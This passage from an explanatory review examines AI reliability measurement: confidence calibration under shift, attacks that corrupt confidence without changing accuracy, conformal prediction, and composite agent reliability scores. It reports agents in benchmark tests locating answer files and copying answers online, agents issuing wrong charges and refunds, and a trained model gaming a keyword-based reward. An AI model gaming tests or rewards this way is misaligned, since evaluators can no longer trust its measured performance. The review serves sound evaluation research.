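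Testers who only want to know whether a model can give a dangerous answer don't need a success rate, because one verified example proves that it can, however many attempts it took. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the judge and the requests measure those quantities accurately. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting the success rate against the number of attempts instead of reporting a single figure. A company that blocks users after ten suspicious requests could then read the curve at ten attempts. A company that releases a model for anyone to run on their own computer, where nobody can limit the attempts, would have to look at the largest numbers of attempts on the curve.

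## Whether confidence holds up when inputs change or are attacked

A change to a system's inputs can leave its accuracy unchanged but make its confidence scores useless. System B from the earlier comparison gave its six correct answers a confidence of 0.99 and its four wrong ones 0.91. If a change to the inputs swapped these two values but left the answers the same, System B would be just as accurate, but it would give its wrong answers higher confidence than its correct ones.

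| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| AUROC | 1 | 0 |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve | 0.113 | 0.738 |
| Brier score | 0.331 | 0.397 |
| Expected calibration error, ten bins | 0.358 | 0.342 |

A system that answers only when its confidence is above 0.95 would go from six answers, all correct, to four, all wrong. A robustness test that recorded only accuracy would not detect this change. The calibration error even improves slightly, because all ten answers stay in the same bin and their average confidence falls from 0.958 to 0.942.

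A classifier's confidence can also stay calibrated when its accuracy drops. If fog cut its accuracy from 60% to 30% and its confidence fell to match, the classifier would be less useful, but users could still judge from its confidence how often it was likely to be wrong. A claim of robustness can therefore refer to the answers, the ranking of the confidence scores or their calibration.

### Calibration under distribution shift

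In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether good calibration on ordinary images carries over to altered ones. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table compares four of their methods. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's scores by a constant, chosen on ordinary images so that confidence matches accuracy. Dropout averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, and an ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

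| Calibration error on distorted images | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error grew quickly as the distortion increased. Its constant corrects only the overconfidence found on ordinary images. If blur then lowers accuracy by 30 points but confidence by only 10, confidence exceeds accuracy by about 20 points. Ensembles were the most robust overall. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten, but took about five times as much computation to run as one.

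Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse. For a model that predicts clicks on online ads, the median calibration error was 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.097 without it when some of the input categories were replaced at random. Completely unfamiliar inputs were even harder. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 classes not seen in training. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

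Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B further on a set of easy science questions, then measured its calibration on three other question sets. The paper also tested distorted images, and its training method had a lower calibration error than most rival methods at every level of distortion.

### Attacks that leave accuracy intact

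An attacker can make a classifier's confidence misleading. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) altered 50,000 ImageNet photographs to make classifiers less confident in their correct labels and more confident in their wrong ones, without changing any predicted label. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, had an accuracy of 76.01% before and after the attack, but the area under its risk–coverage curve (lower is better) rose from 0.070 to 0.457. The attack did not use the classifier's internal parameters.

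Ranking the labels at random would have given an area of 0.24, the classifier's error rate, so the attacked scores ranked them much worse than chance. The worst possible area at this accuracy is about 0.58, and an attack with full access to the classifier reached 0.555. After an attack with similar access to another classifier, EfficientNet, nearly all of the fifth of labels it was most confident in were wrong. That attack changed pixel values by an average of less than one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

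Such small changes are enough because the attack only has to change which labels the model is most confident in, not the labels themselves. It partly succeeds if a single wrong label moves above a correct one in the confidence ranking. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that a company that monitors only its model's accuracy would not notice the attack. Their example is a lender that approves the applicants its model is most sure will repay.

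The attacker needs to know the correct labels or have another accurate model to estimate them. This limits large-scale attacks, but someone trying to bankrupt the lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval without knowing which approvals are correct.

Training a classifier to decline doubtful cases did not prevent the damage. One such classifier's error rate on the images it accepted rose from 0.67% to 8.29% under attack, while its overall accuracy stayed at 93.54%. An ensemble of five ResNet50 networks was more resistant than a single one, but the area under its curve still rose from 0.064 to as much as 0.381. Standard adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, gave no significant protection.

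The organization that runs a model could also manipulate its confidence. Rabanser studies how an operator could make a model artificially uncertain about chosen inputs, then cite that uncertainty as a reason to deny service. A calibration audit can expose this by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. If a lender's model reports 55% confidence in its predictions for a group of applicants, but 90% of those predictions are correct, the gap is suspicious. Rabanser's defense adds a cryptographic proof to the audit so that the operator can't substitute a different model for the test, but the auditor's test data still has to include the affected group.

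### What robust training does to confidence

Adversarial training makes classifiers more accurate under attack and may also improve their confidence scores. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers of the same designs. The adversarially trained classifiers were consistently less confident in their wrong labels, even on unaltered images.

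A model can become less confident without becoming better calibrated. For example, a classifier that is right 85% of the time but reports 60% confidence is underconfident by 25 points. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained models are not better calibrated in general.

They do report a large difference in average calibration error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 0.67 for the ordinary classifiers and 0.19 for the robust ones. The 0.67 is hard to reconcile with the usual formula, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of these images correctly, so if they are also highly confident, the gap can't be anywhere near 0.67. Even on distorted images, the median error for uncorrected classifiers in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues was only 0.127. Some of the robust classifiers were also trained on extra data that the ordinary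 ones lacked, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

The results on ranking are more informative. On unaltered images, both groups were about equally good at giving their errors lower confidence than their correct answers. Under an attack similar to those used in training, only the robust classifiers could still do this. Under an unfamiliar attack, the two groups were again about equal, which suggests that the benefit was largely limited to the kind of attack used in training.

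Poor calibration can also make a model look robust when it isn't. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that recalibrating several extremely overconfident models caused a significant drop in their measured robustness. The cause resembles the rounding problem that Croce and Hein found, where extreme scores left the attack with no gradient to follow. Ordinary recalibration was not enough for an extremely underconfident model, and the testers had to search for the scaling that made the attack work best. Anyone measuring robustness should try rescaling a model's scores first, which takes little compute and needn't change any of its answers.

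### Thresholds that do not transfer between question sets

For language models, distribution shift often means that a developer sets a confidence threshold on one kind of question and users ask another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 uncertainty methods this way. They used 500 labelled questions to find the threshold that would catch a target share of wrong answers, then applied it to 1,000 trivia questions. A threshold meant to catch 80% of wrong answers that caught only 60% had an error of 0.20. The table gives the average error over all targets from 0% to 100% for Llama-3-8B.

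| Method | Threshold set on trivia | Set on Google searches | Set on math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Probe on internal states | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Semantic entropy and the probability of "True" were equally dependable when the threshold came from other trivia questions, but not when it came from math problems. AUROC would not show this difference, because it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. Only four of the 19 methods, including semantic entropy, kept the error below 0.10 in every trivia test.

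A shift in inputs doesn't explain all of the error. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the semantic entropy threshold worked slightly better when it came from math problems (0.045) than from trivia (0.060).

Bakman and colleagues also altered the questions. Adding one or two typing errors, or three earlier questions and answers in the same chat, made little difference to how well most methods ranked right answers above wrong ones. Adding an instruction to sound confident worsened the rankings more, especially for methods based on token probabilities. Methods that compare repeated answers were less affected, perhaps because the instruction changes how firmly the model words an answer more than which answer it gives.

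### Stated confidence under altered prompts

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for small changes to questions that would lower a model's stated confidence and were meant to preserve each question's meaning. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on medical, general and reasoning questions, 200 from each of three datasets, and asked for confidence in four ways, such as after step-by-step reasoning.

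One search, which replaced words with synonyms, lowered confidence on 29% of the questions, by an average of 18.5 percentage points where it worked. A cruder search, which also swapped and removed words, lowered it on 42.5% of the questions, by an average of 17.6 points. Larger models were affected too. The cruder search lowered GPT-4o's confidence on 38% of questions, though by an average of only 11 points. Most of the defenses the researchers tried did not help or made matters worse.

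Unlike the attack on image classifiers, the two searches often changed the answers as well as the confidence. The first changed 22% of the originally correct answers and 35% of the wrong ones, and the second changed 42% and 74%. Some of the lower confidence scores are therefore for different answers. A fall in average confidence also doesn't show that error detection got worse, since lower confidence in a wrong answer is an improvement. Measuring the effect on error detection would require comparing AUROC before and after the change. Wrong answers changed more often, which fits the idea behind sampling methods that a model's errors are less stable than its correct answers.

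In another test, Obadinma and Zhu used altered sentences from an existing benchmark, designed to cause wrong answers rather than to lower confidence. Stated confidence fell by at most 5%, and they describe it as generally robust to such changes. But the alterations also reduced accuracy. A model becomes more overconfident if its accuracy falls while its confidence barely moves, so stable confidence is undesirable here.

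Some evaluations are designed in a way that would miss a model staying just as confident while its accuracy falls. In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026) measured the accuracy of ten open models on questions with typing errors, paraphrases and adversarial rewording, but measured their calibration only on the original questions. Such a model would therefore lose points for accuracy but not for calibration.

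### Questions with a false premise

A question can also mislead a model without any attack. In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026) asked four small open models for biographies of 77 people with invented names, such as "Albert Einstan". A model could point out the problem, describe the real person with the similar name, or invent a life story. The researchers tested how well uncertainty scores identified the responses that contained hallucinations.

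Simple entropy had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.75, depending on the model. The best existing method for each model reached 0.71 to 0.86, usually by scoring each factual claim separately. The paper reports that its new method beats the best existing one by 0.1 to 0.2 on average. However, its detailed results imply an average gain of about 0.07, even if the better of the method's two versions is chosen for each model. On one model, the new method did worse than an existing one.

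Much of what the new method adds is an outside check that searches Wikidata, a public database, for the person described. If the search finds no match and the model hasn't declined to answer, the method reverses the usual score, so that fluent, high-probability text counts as more suspicious. This is reasonable for invented people, but it measures something different from the model's own uncertainty.

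The experiment also doesn't show how much false premises harm existing methods, because it has no matching set of questions with the premises corrected. When Zhang and colleagues added 50 questions about real people, the existing methods improved on some models and got worse on others.

### Conformal prediction

All of these studies measure how confidence behaves on particular tests. Conformal prediction instead offers a guarantee. It gives a set of possible answers and promises that the set will contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a classifier, a common version works like this:

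1. Collect labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, say 99 photographs.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A high score means the correct label surprised the classifier.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of examples and α is the permitted error rate. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest score. Call it q.
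4. For a new photograph, return every label whose score is at most q.

Suppose q is 0.85, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the classifier gives a photograph 60% for dog, 25% for wolf, 10% for fox and 5% for cat, the set is dog and wolf. If it gives a blurrier photograph 36%, 30%, 21% and 13% for the same labels in the same order, the set grows to dog, wolf and fox.

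The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

This holds because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any position when all 100 are sorted. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which puts it at or below q. Ties can only raise this chance. The argument works only if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

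The guarantee does not require the classifier to be accurate or well calibrated. However, a poor classifier needs larger sets to meet it, and a set that lists every label is useless even though it always contains the correct one.

The 90% probability is an average over possible calibration examples as well as new photographs. With a particular group of 99 calibration examples, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a group of 999.

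The method is harder to apply to language models because an open question has no fixed list of possible answers. A tester can sample several answers and build the set from those, but the set can't contain the right answer if the model never gives it. A model that always answered "falcon" to the marine mammal question would fail at any threshold. The guarantee also depends on the labels. If a model judge marked the calibration answers, the guarantee is that the set will contain an answer the judge would accept.

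### When the mix of inputs changes

In conformal prediction, coverage means the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, whereas in selective answering it means the share of questions answered. Conformal coverage is an average, so it can hide large differences between groups.

Suppose 80% of a hospital's scans come from a new scanner and 20% from an old one. Coverage is 95% on the new scanner and 70% on the old one, so the average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, the guaranteed level. A patient scanned on the old one still has a 30% chance of getting a prediction set without the right diagnosis.

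If the hospital then uses both scanners equally, coverage falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%. The guarantee fails because the new scans come from a different mixture than the calibration scans, even though the classifier is no worse on either kind of scan.

Two simple remedies are available when the groups are known. The hospital could calculate a separate threshold for each scanner, which would give at least 90% coverage on both and therefore on any mixture of them. This requires enough labelled scans from each machine. Or, if it knows the new shares, it could weight the calibration scans to match, counting each new-scanner scan 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each old-scanner scan 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. Weighting restores average coverage but can leave one scanner with lower coverage. Neither remedy helps with a third scanner introduced after the thresholds were set.

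An attacker can also break the coverage guarantee. Suppose a classifier's top label is correct for 76% of images, and its prediction sets contain the correct label for 90% because some include second and third choices. An attack like the one by Galil and El-Yaniv could raise the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers until the sets for those images no longer included the correct label. Coverage could then fall to 76% with no change in accuracy.

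### How the guarantee compares with a robustness certificate

Conformal prediction and the certificates that Cohen and colleagues obtained by randomized smoothing both come with mathematical proofs, but they rule out different failures.

| | Conformal prediction | Robustness certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it promises | The set contains the right answer | The answer stays the same |
| Where it applies | On average over new inputs | To one particular input |
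| Main assumption | New inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples | The change is within a stated size |
| Labelled examples | Required | Not required for the certificate itself |
| Permitted failure rate | Chosen by the user, often 10% | Only sampling error, 0.1% in the procedure by Cohen and colleagues |
| What it leaves out | Attacks, and changes in the mix of inputs | Whether the answer is right, and larger or different changes |

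A certificate can guarantee that a wrong label stays the same under small changes to the input. If a smoothed classifier labels a dog as a wolf with a large certified radius, no small change to the image will correct the label. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, but it is measured on test images. Anyone who expects the same figure on new images is assuming that they resemble the test set. Conformal prediction relies on a similar assumption.

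Robust conformal prediction combines the two. Suppose a certificate shows that an attacker can raise the correct label's score by at most M. Before the attack, that score is at most q with 90% probability, so after the attack it is at most q + M with at least 90% probability. Raising the threshold from q to q + M therefore preserves the guarantee.

Randomized smoothing can supply the limit. The tester averages each label's score over many noisy copies of the image, for the calibration examples as well as the new ones. If the noise level is σ and the attacker's change has an ℓ2 size of at most ε, the threshold becomes

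Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the function used for certified radii and Φ reverses it. With q = 0.85, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the threshold rises from 0.85 to about 0.94, so the set includes every label with an average probability of at least 0.06 instead of 0.15. If the dog photograph has the same four probabilities after averaging, its set grows from dog and wolf to dog, wolf and fox.

Larger attacks quickly make the sets useless. At ε = 1, the threshold is about 0.999, so the set includes any label with a probability above roughly 0.1%. The averages come from a limited number of noisy copies, so a valid guarantee must also allow for sampling error.

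Certified guarantees can also apply to the confidence score itself. Obadinma and Zhu cite work that used them to study attacks on confidence derived from a network's internal scores, but not on confidence stated in words.

The combined guarantee requires that the original images come from the same source as the calibration examples and that the attacker's changes stay within the limit ε. It would cover small alterations to the hospital's scans but not the switch to using the two scanners equally. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because an attacker who can write any text is not restricted to small changes.

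## Combining measures into one reliability score

A system can be accurate but badly calibrated, or robust to typing errors but easy to attack, so someone comparing two systems on a dozen measurements may find that each does better on some of them. Several research groups have tried to merge such measurements into one number. They must choose a common scale and decide how much each measurement counts, and either choice can change which system scores higher.

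Earlier benchmark suites mostly did not combine measures into one reliability score. Salla and colleagues point out that GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks, measured accuracy and neglected reliability. HELM covered more properties but reported each one separately.

### A score for AI agents

The most detailed attempt comes from a Princeton University group that tested AI agents. In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan start from what people mean by a reliable coworker, someone who gets the same task right every time (consistency), copes when conditions are poor (robustness), admits when they are unsure (predictability), and makes mistakes that others can fix (safety). They argue that aviation, nuclear and automotive engineers arrived at these four dimensions independently.

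The group divided the dimensions into twelve metrics, each with a best possible score of 1. The table gives the range of scores for 15 agents on the project's public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Dimension | Metric | What gives a high score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Always succeeding, or always failing, at a given task | 0.55–0.87 |
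| Consistency | Mix of actions | Using the same kinds of action in every successful run | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Taking the same steps in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Similar cost, time and number of actions in every run | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Keeping accuracy when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Format | Keeping accuracy when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
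| Robustness | Wording | Keeping accuracy when the instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | A low expected calibration error | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | A high AUROC | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier | A low Brier score | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks with a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Severity | Mild violations, when they happen | 0.39–0.88 |

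Princeton University's *Methodology* page defines the calculations. The metric for the order of actions is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's steps into another's. Dividing that number by the length of the longer run and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score. If an agent searches, reads and writes in one run, but searches, writes and reads in the next, two of the three steps need changing and the score is 0.33. The metric for the mix of actions is 1 because the mix is identical in both runs. The resource metric is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and similar quantities. If v is 0.25, the metric is 0.78. Each robustness metric is the accuracy after the change divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 1.

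The overall score combines three of the four dimensions:

consistency = ⅓ × outcome + ⅓ × average of the two action metrics + ⅓ × resources

robustness = average of the three robustness metrics

predictability = 1 − Brier score

overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Averaging the two action metrics first keeps them from making up half of the consistency score. Predictability uses only the Brier score because that already reflects both calibration and discrimination.

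Safety has its own formula and stays out of the overall score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. The researchers leave safety out of the combined score because rare disasters matter more than average behavior. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% should not score well just because the harm is rare. They therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, which good results elsewhere cannot offset. They say they are still working out how to measure safety.

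But the safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness. The agent in the example would score 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and so would an agent with minor violations in 4% of its tasks. One agent on the dashboard has a rounded safety score of 1.00 even though it broke a rule in about 1% of its tasks. Applying a hard constraint requires looking at the violations themselves.

### What the tests found

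The 15 agents used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They attempted tasks from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web or in files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tool calls fail, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and a language model checked the record for violations. They turned off random token sampling where they could, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests.

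Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only modestly while accuracy has risen quickly. Newer agents were better calibrated, but on one benchmark most agents' confidence distinguished their successes from their failures no better than chance. Agents tended to take similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

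An agent's reliability score depends heavily on the tasks used to test it. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it an overall reliability of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other. That difference is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 15 agents on the dashboard.

The researchers also had to fix the GAIA tests. An agent could open a folder that held the correct answers, see from file paths that it was taking a well-known benchmark, and find copies of the answers online. An agent that looks up answers would seem more accurate, and probably more consistent, than it is.

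The robustness tests cover only accidental changes. The researchers leave attacks such as planted instructions to future work, although one safety check covers customers who try to persuade the agent to break its rules. A high robustness score therefore reflects average performance under everyday disturbances and gives no bound on worst-case performance.

The disturbances were also mild. In the published procedure, a fault hits 20% of tool calls, but the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) end in a failure the agent has to handle. This may be why ten of the 15 agents scored at least 0.98 for faults. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, disrupted up to 60% of calls and found clearer differences. The share of tasks agents solved at least once in three attempts hardly changed,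 but the share they solved all three times fell sharply. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three models, the gap between the two figures grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro started ahead of GLM-5-Turbo but lost nearly twice as much.

### Whether the score is independent of accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues say they designed the metrics so that "accuracy gains don't automatically lead to reliability gains". They say accuracy concerns how often failures happen, while reliability concerns the nature of those failures. The formulas only partly separate reliability from accuracy.

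If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, its outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)². Suppose two agents both have 60% accuracy over many runs. The first always solves the same 60% of the tasks, so its consistency is 1. The second has a 60% chance of solving each task, so its consistency is 0.04. This difference matters because a developer can avoid giving an agent tasks that it always fails.

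If the second agent improves to a 90% chance of success on every task, its consistency rises to 0.64, even though its failures are as unpredictable as before. An agent with average accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)² on consistency, so any agent with 90% accuracy scores at least 0.64. With only five runs per task, chance agreement between runs raises the expected scores in these examples from 0.04 to 0.23 and from 0.64 to 0.71.

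The same floor helps very weak agents. The least accurate agent on the dashboard solved 16.7% of its tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, because it repeatedly failed the same tasks.

The original formula was meant to prevent this. It divided the variance of a task's results by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at success rate p. But pass-or-fail results always have exactly that variance, so the ratio was 1 for any task with mixed results. A standard correction for small samples then pushed the ratio above 1, and all these tasks scored 0. Four readers noticed the mistake. The new formula, 1 − 4p(1 − p), compares the variance with the largest possible at any success rate. Four successes in five attempts now score 0.36 instead of 0. Scores now change smoothly with the success rate, but they are no longer adjusted for accuracy.

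The robustness ratio divides accuracy after rewording by accuracy before, so it can favor the less accurate agent. If rewording cuts one agent's accuracy from 50% to 45% and another's from 90% to 72%, the first scores 0.90 and the second 0.80. The ratio correctly reflects that the first agent changed less, but a buyer who looks only at this score would choose the worse agent, because the second still completes far more reworded tasks. The ratio also gives the same score to a fall from 20% to 16% as to the fall from 90% to 72%, although the first means 4 more failed tasks in 100 and the second means 18.

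Predictability depends on accuracy whenever agents are overconfident. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so each gain in accuracy raises its reliability. But an inaccurate agent can still score well on predictability if it reports low confidence. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.43, but it would have scored 0.86 if it had reported 16.7% confidence every time.

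In the dashboard's figures for the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with predictability and 0.43 with outcome consistency. Accuracy and overall reliability are plainly not independent in practice, though some of the correlation may reflect real progress on both, since newer models tend to be better in several ways at once.

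A later experiment shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good score on every metric. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied four of the metrics to agents that reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Five agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and no agent's confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance. If the agents had reported 32.1% on every run, predictability would have been about 0.56. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, but an agent with nearly 100% accuracy has little room to be inconsistent.

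Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent is trivially consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect and that two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering. They also call their method of separating reliability from accuracy one of several possible strategies.

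This is a good argument for measuring reliability, and the two agents with 60% accuracy support it. It is less convincing as an argument that reliability lags behind accuracy, because that claim compares progress on two different scales. Robustness makes up a third of the score and is already between 0.84 and 0.99, so it has little room to rise. The overall score falls short of perfect by 0.31 for the worst agent and 0.13 for the best, a large difference. Rabanser and colleagues concede that reliability could be improving quickly even if accuracy is improving faster. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they doubt the trend will stay linear because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

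### Equal weights, unequal influence

A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews, criticizes the equal weights. A bank would care more about violations than about varying costs, while the reverse might be true for a research assistant's users, and the reviewer finds no guidance on how to choose the weights. The reviewer also warns that correlated metrics could count the same strength twice.

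Another difficulty is that the dimension whose values vary most has the most effect on the ranking, even when each dimension makes up a third of the score. In the dashboard, predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency and robustness each span only 0.15. Predictability accounts for about 70% of the variation in overall reliability, and the other two for about 15% each (calculated from the table).

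The top two agents show how fragile the order can be:

| | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Equal weights | Weights of 40%, 20% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-ranked agent | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| Second-ranked agent | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.863 | 0.876 |

The second agent is better on two of the three dimensions and takes the lead as soon as predictability counts for less.

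A scale from 0 to 1 also doesn't give the metrics a common meaning. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, but an agent that reported 50% confidence after every task would score 0.75 for predictability whatever its accuracy, even though its reports would be useless. Nine of the 15 agents scored below 0.75.

### The Composite Reliability Score

Salla and colleagues combined a different set of measures for ten open language models answering questions. Their Composite Reliability Score (CRS), from December 2025, has three parts:

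- Calibration: C = max(0, 1 − ECE / ECE_max), where ECE is the expected calibration error and ECE_max is the largest one among the models in the comparison.
- Robustness: R = accuracy on altered questions / accuracy on the original ones.
- Uncertainty: U = (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.5, so chance scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The CRS is normally the plain average of the three measures. Salla and colleagues treat a score of 0.8 or more as high reliability, suitable for use with minimal supervision. In their scheme, systems scoring from 0.6 to 0.8 need human oversight, and those scoring lower are unsuitable for safety-critical use.

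This score reflects a quite different idea of reliability from the agent score. Two of its three parts grade confidence, compared with one of three in the agent score, and none measures whether a model gives the same answer twice. The robustness part averages adversarial rewording with milder changes, so it understates the damage an attacker could do.

The calibration part is flawed because ECE_max comes from the worst model in the comparison, so every model's score depends on which others are included. For example, a model with R = 0.78, U = 0.73 and an ECE of 0.031 has a C of 0.50 and a CRS of 0.67 if the worst model's ECE is 0.062. Adding a model with an ECE of 0.31 raises C to 0.90 and the CRS to 0.80, which moves the first model from "human oversight" to "minimal supervision" even though it has not changed. The addition also shrinks the differences in C between the other models, so calibration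 has less effect on their ranking. Salla and colleagues acknowledge that this scaling can exaggerate small gaps, but leave alternatives for later work.

The published numbers don't fully match the formulas either. Mistral-8x22B should have a C of 0.50, given its calibration error of 0.031 and the worst model's error of 0.062 (Falcon-7B), but the paper lists 0.91. According to the paper, the CRS uses recalibrated predictions, but the recalibrated errors it reports don't give 0.91 either. For the three lowest-scoring models, the CRS is higher than the average of its parts. Falcon-7B has a CRS of 0.52 and an average of 0.31, LLaMA-3-7B has 0.57 and 0.38, and Mistral-7B has 0.63 and 0.58. A CRS of 0.58 would put Mistral-7B in the lowest category.

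Salla and colleagues tested two other sets of weights and report that the order of the top three and the bottom three stayed the same. Recalculating from the published parts gives:

| Weights for C, R and U | Mistral-8x22B | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.81 | 0.760 | 0.753 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.83 | 0.780 | 0.783 |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 0.79 | 0.748 | 0.743 |

Second and third place swap when calibration counts for half the score, but the gap between them is smaller than the paper's margin of error. The leader stays first, but with the third set of weights it drops below 0.8 and loses its "high" rating. A decision based on the score can therefore change even when the ranking doesn't.

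The stability of the top and bottom ranks also isn't much evidence for the score. Mistral-8x22B has the highest value on all three parts, so no set of weights could displace it. The bottom three models rank below all the others, and in the same order, on every part, so they can't move either. Weights matter only for models with mixed strengths. If uncertainty counted for 50%, robustness for 30% and calibration for 20%, Gemma 2 would rise from sixth place to fourth.

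### One number or a profile

The practical argument for a single score is that people who have to choose between systems will rank them somehow. If a purchasing department ranks 15 candidates with a published formula, others can at least see and dispute the trade-offs. A single score can also encourage work on reliability. Rabanser and colleagues plan a "reliability index", which they hope will push researchers and companies to compete on reliability as they already do on accuracy. Companies also see demand for such scores. Credal's *Agent Reliability Score*, from a firm that offers a platform for building agents, rates each customer's agent from 0 to 100 on the customer's own test cases and gives the separate metrics beside the total.

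A combined score can also be used as a training target. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on math problems with a reward split equally among a correct answer, the required sections in the right order, references back to earlier sections, and accurate confidence. The trained models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and their confidence estimates became more informative.

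The total from the same reward can conceal whether an answer is correct. A wrong answer with perfect formatting and 0% confidence scores 0.75, while a correct answer with 100% confidence scores 0.50 if its sections are out of order and it refers to none of them. Developers who aim for a high total will improve whichever part is easiest to improve. The reward gives points for references based only on whether three words are present. After training with it, the smallest model mentioned its "understanding" section in 94% of its solutions to one set of problems, up from 7%.

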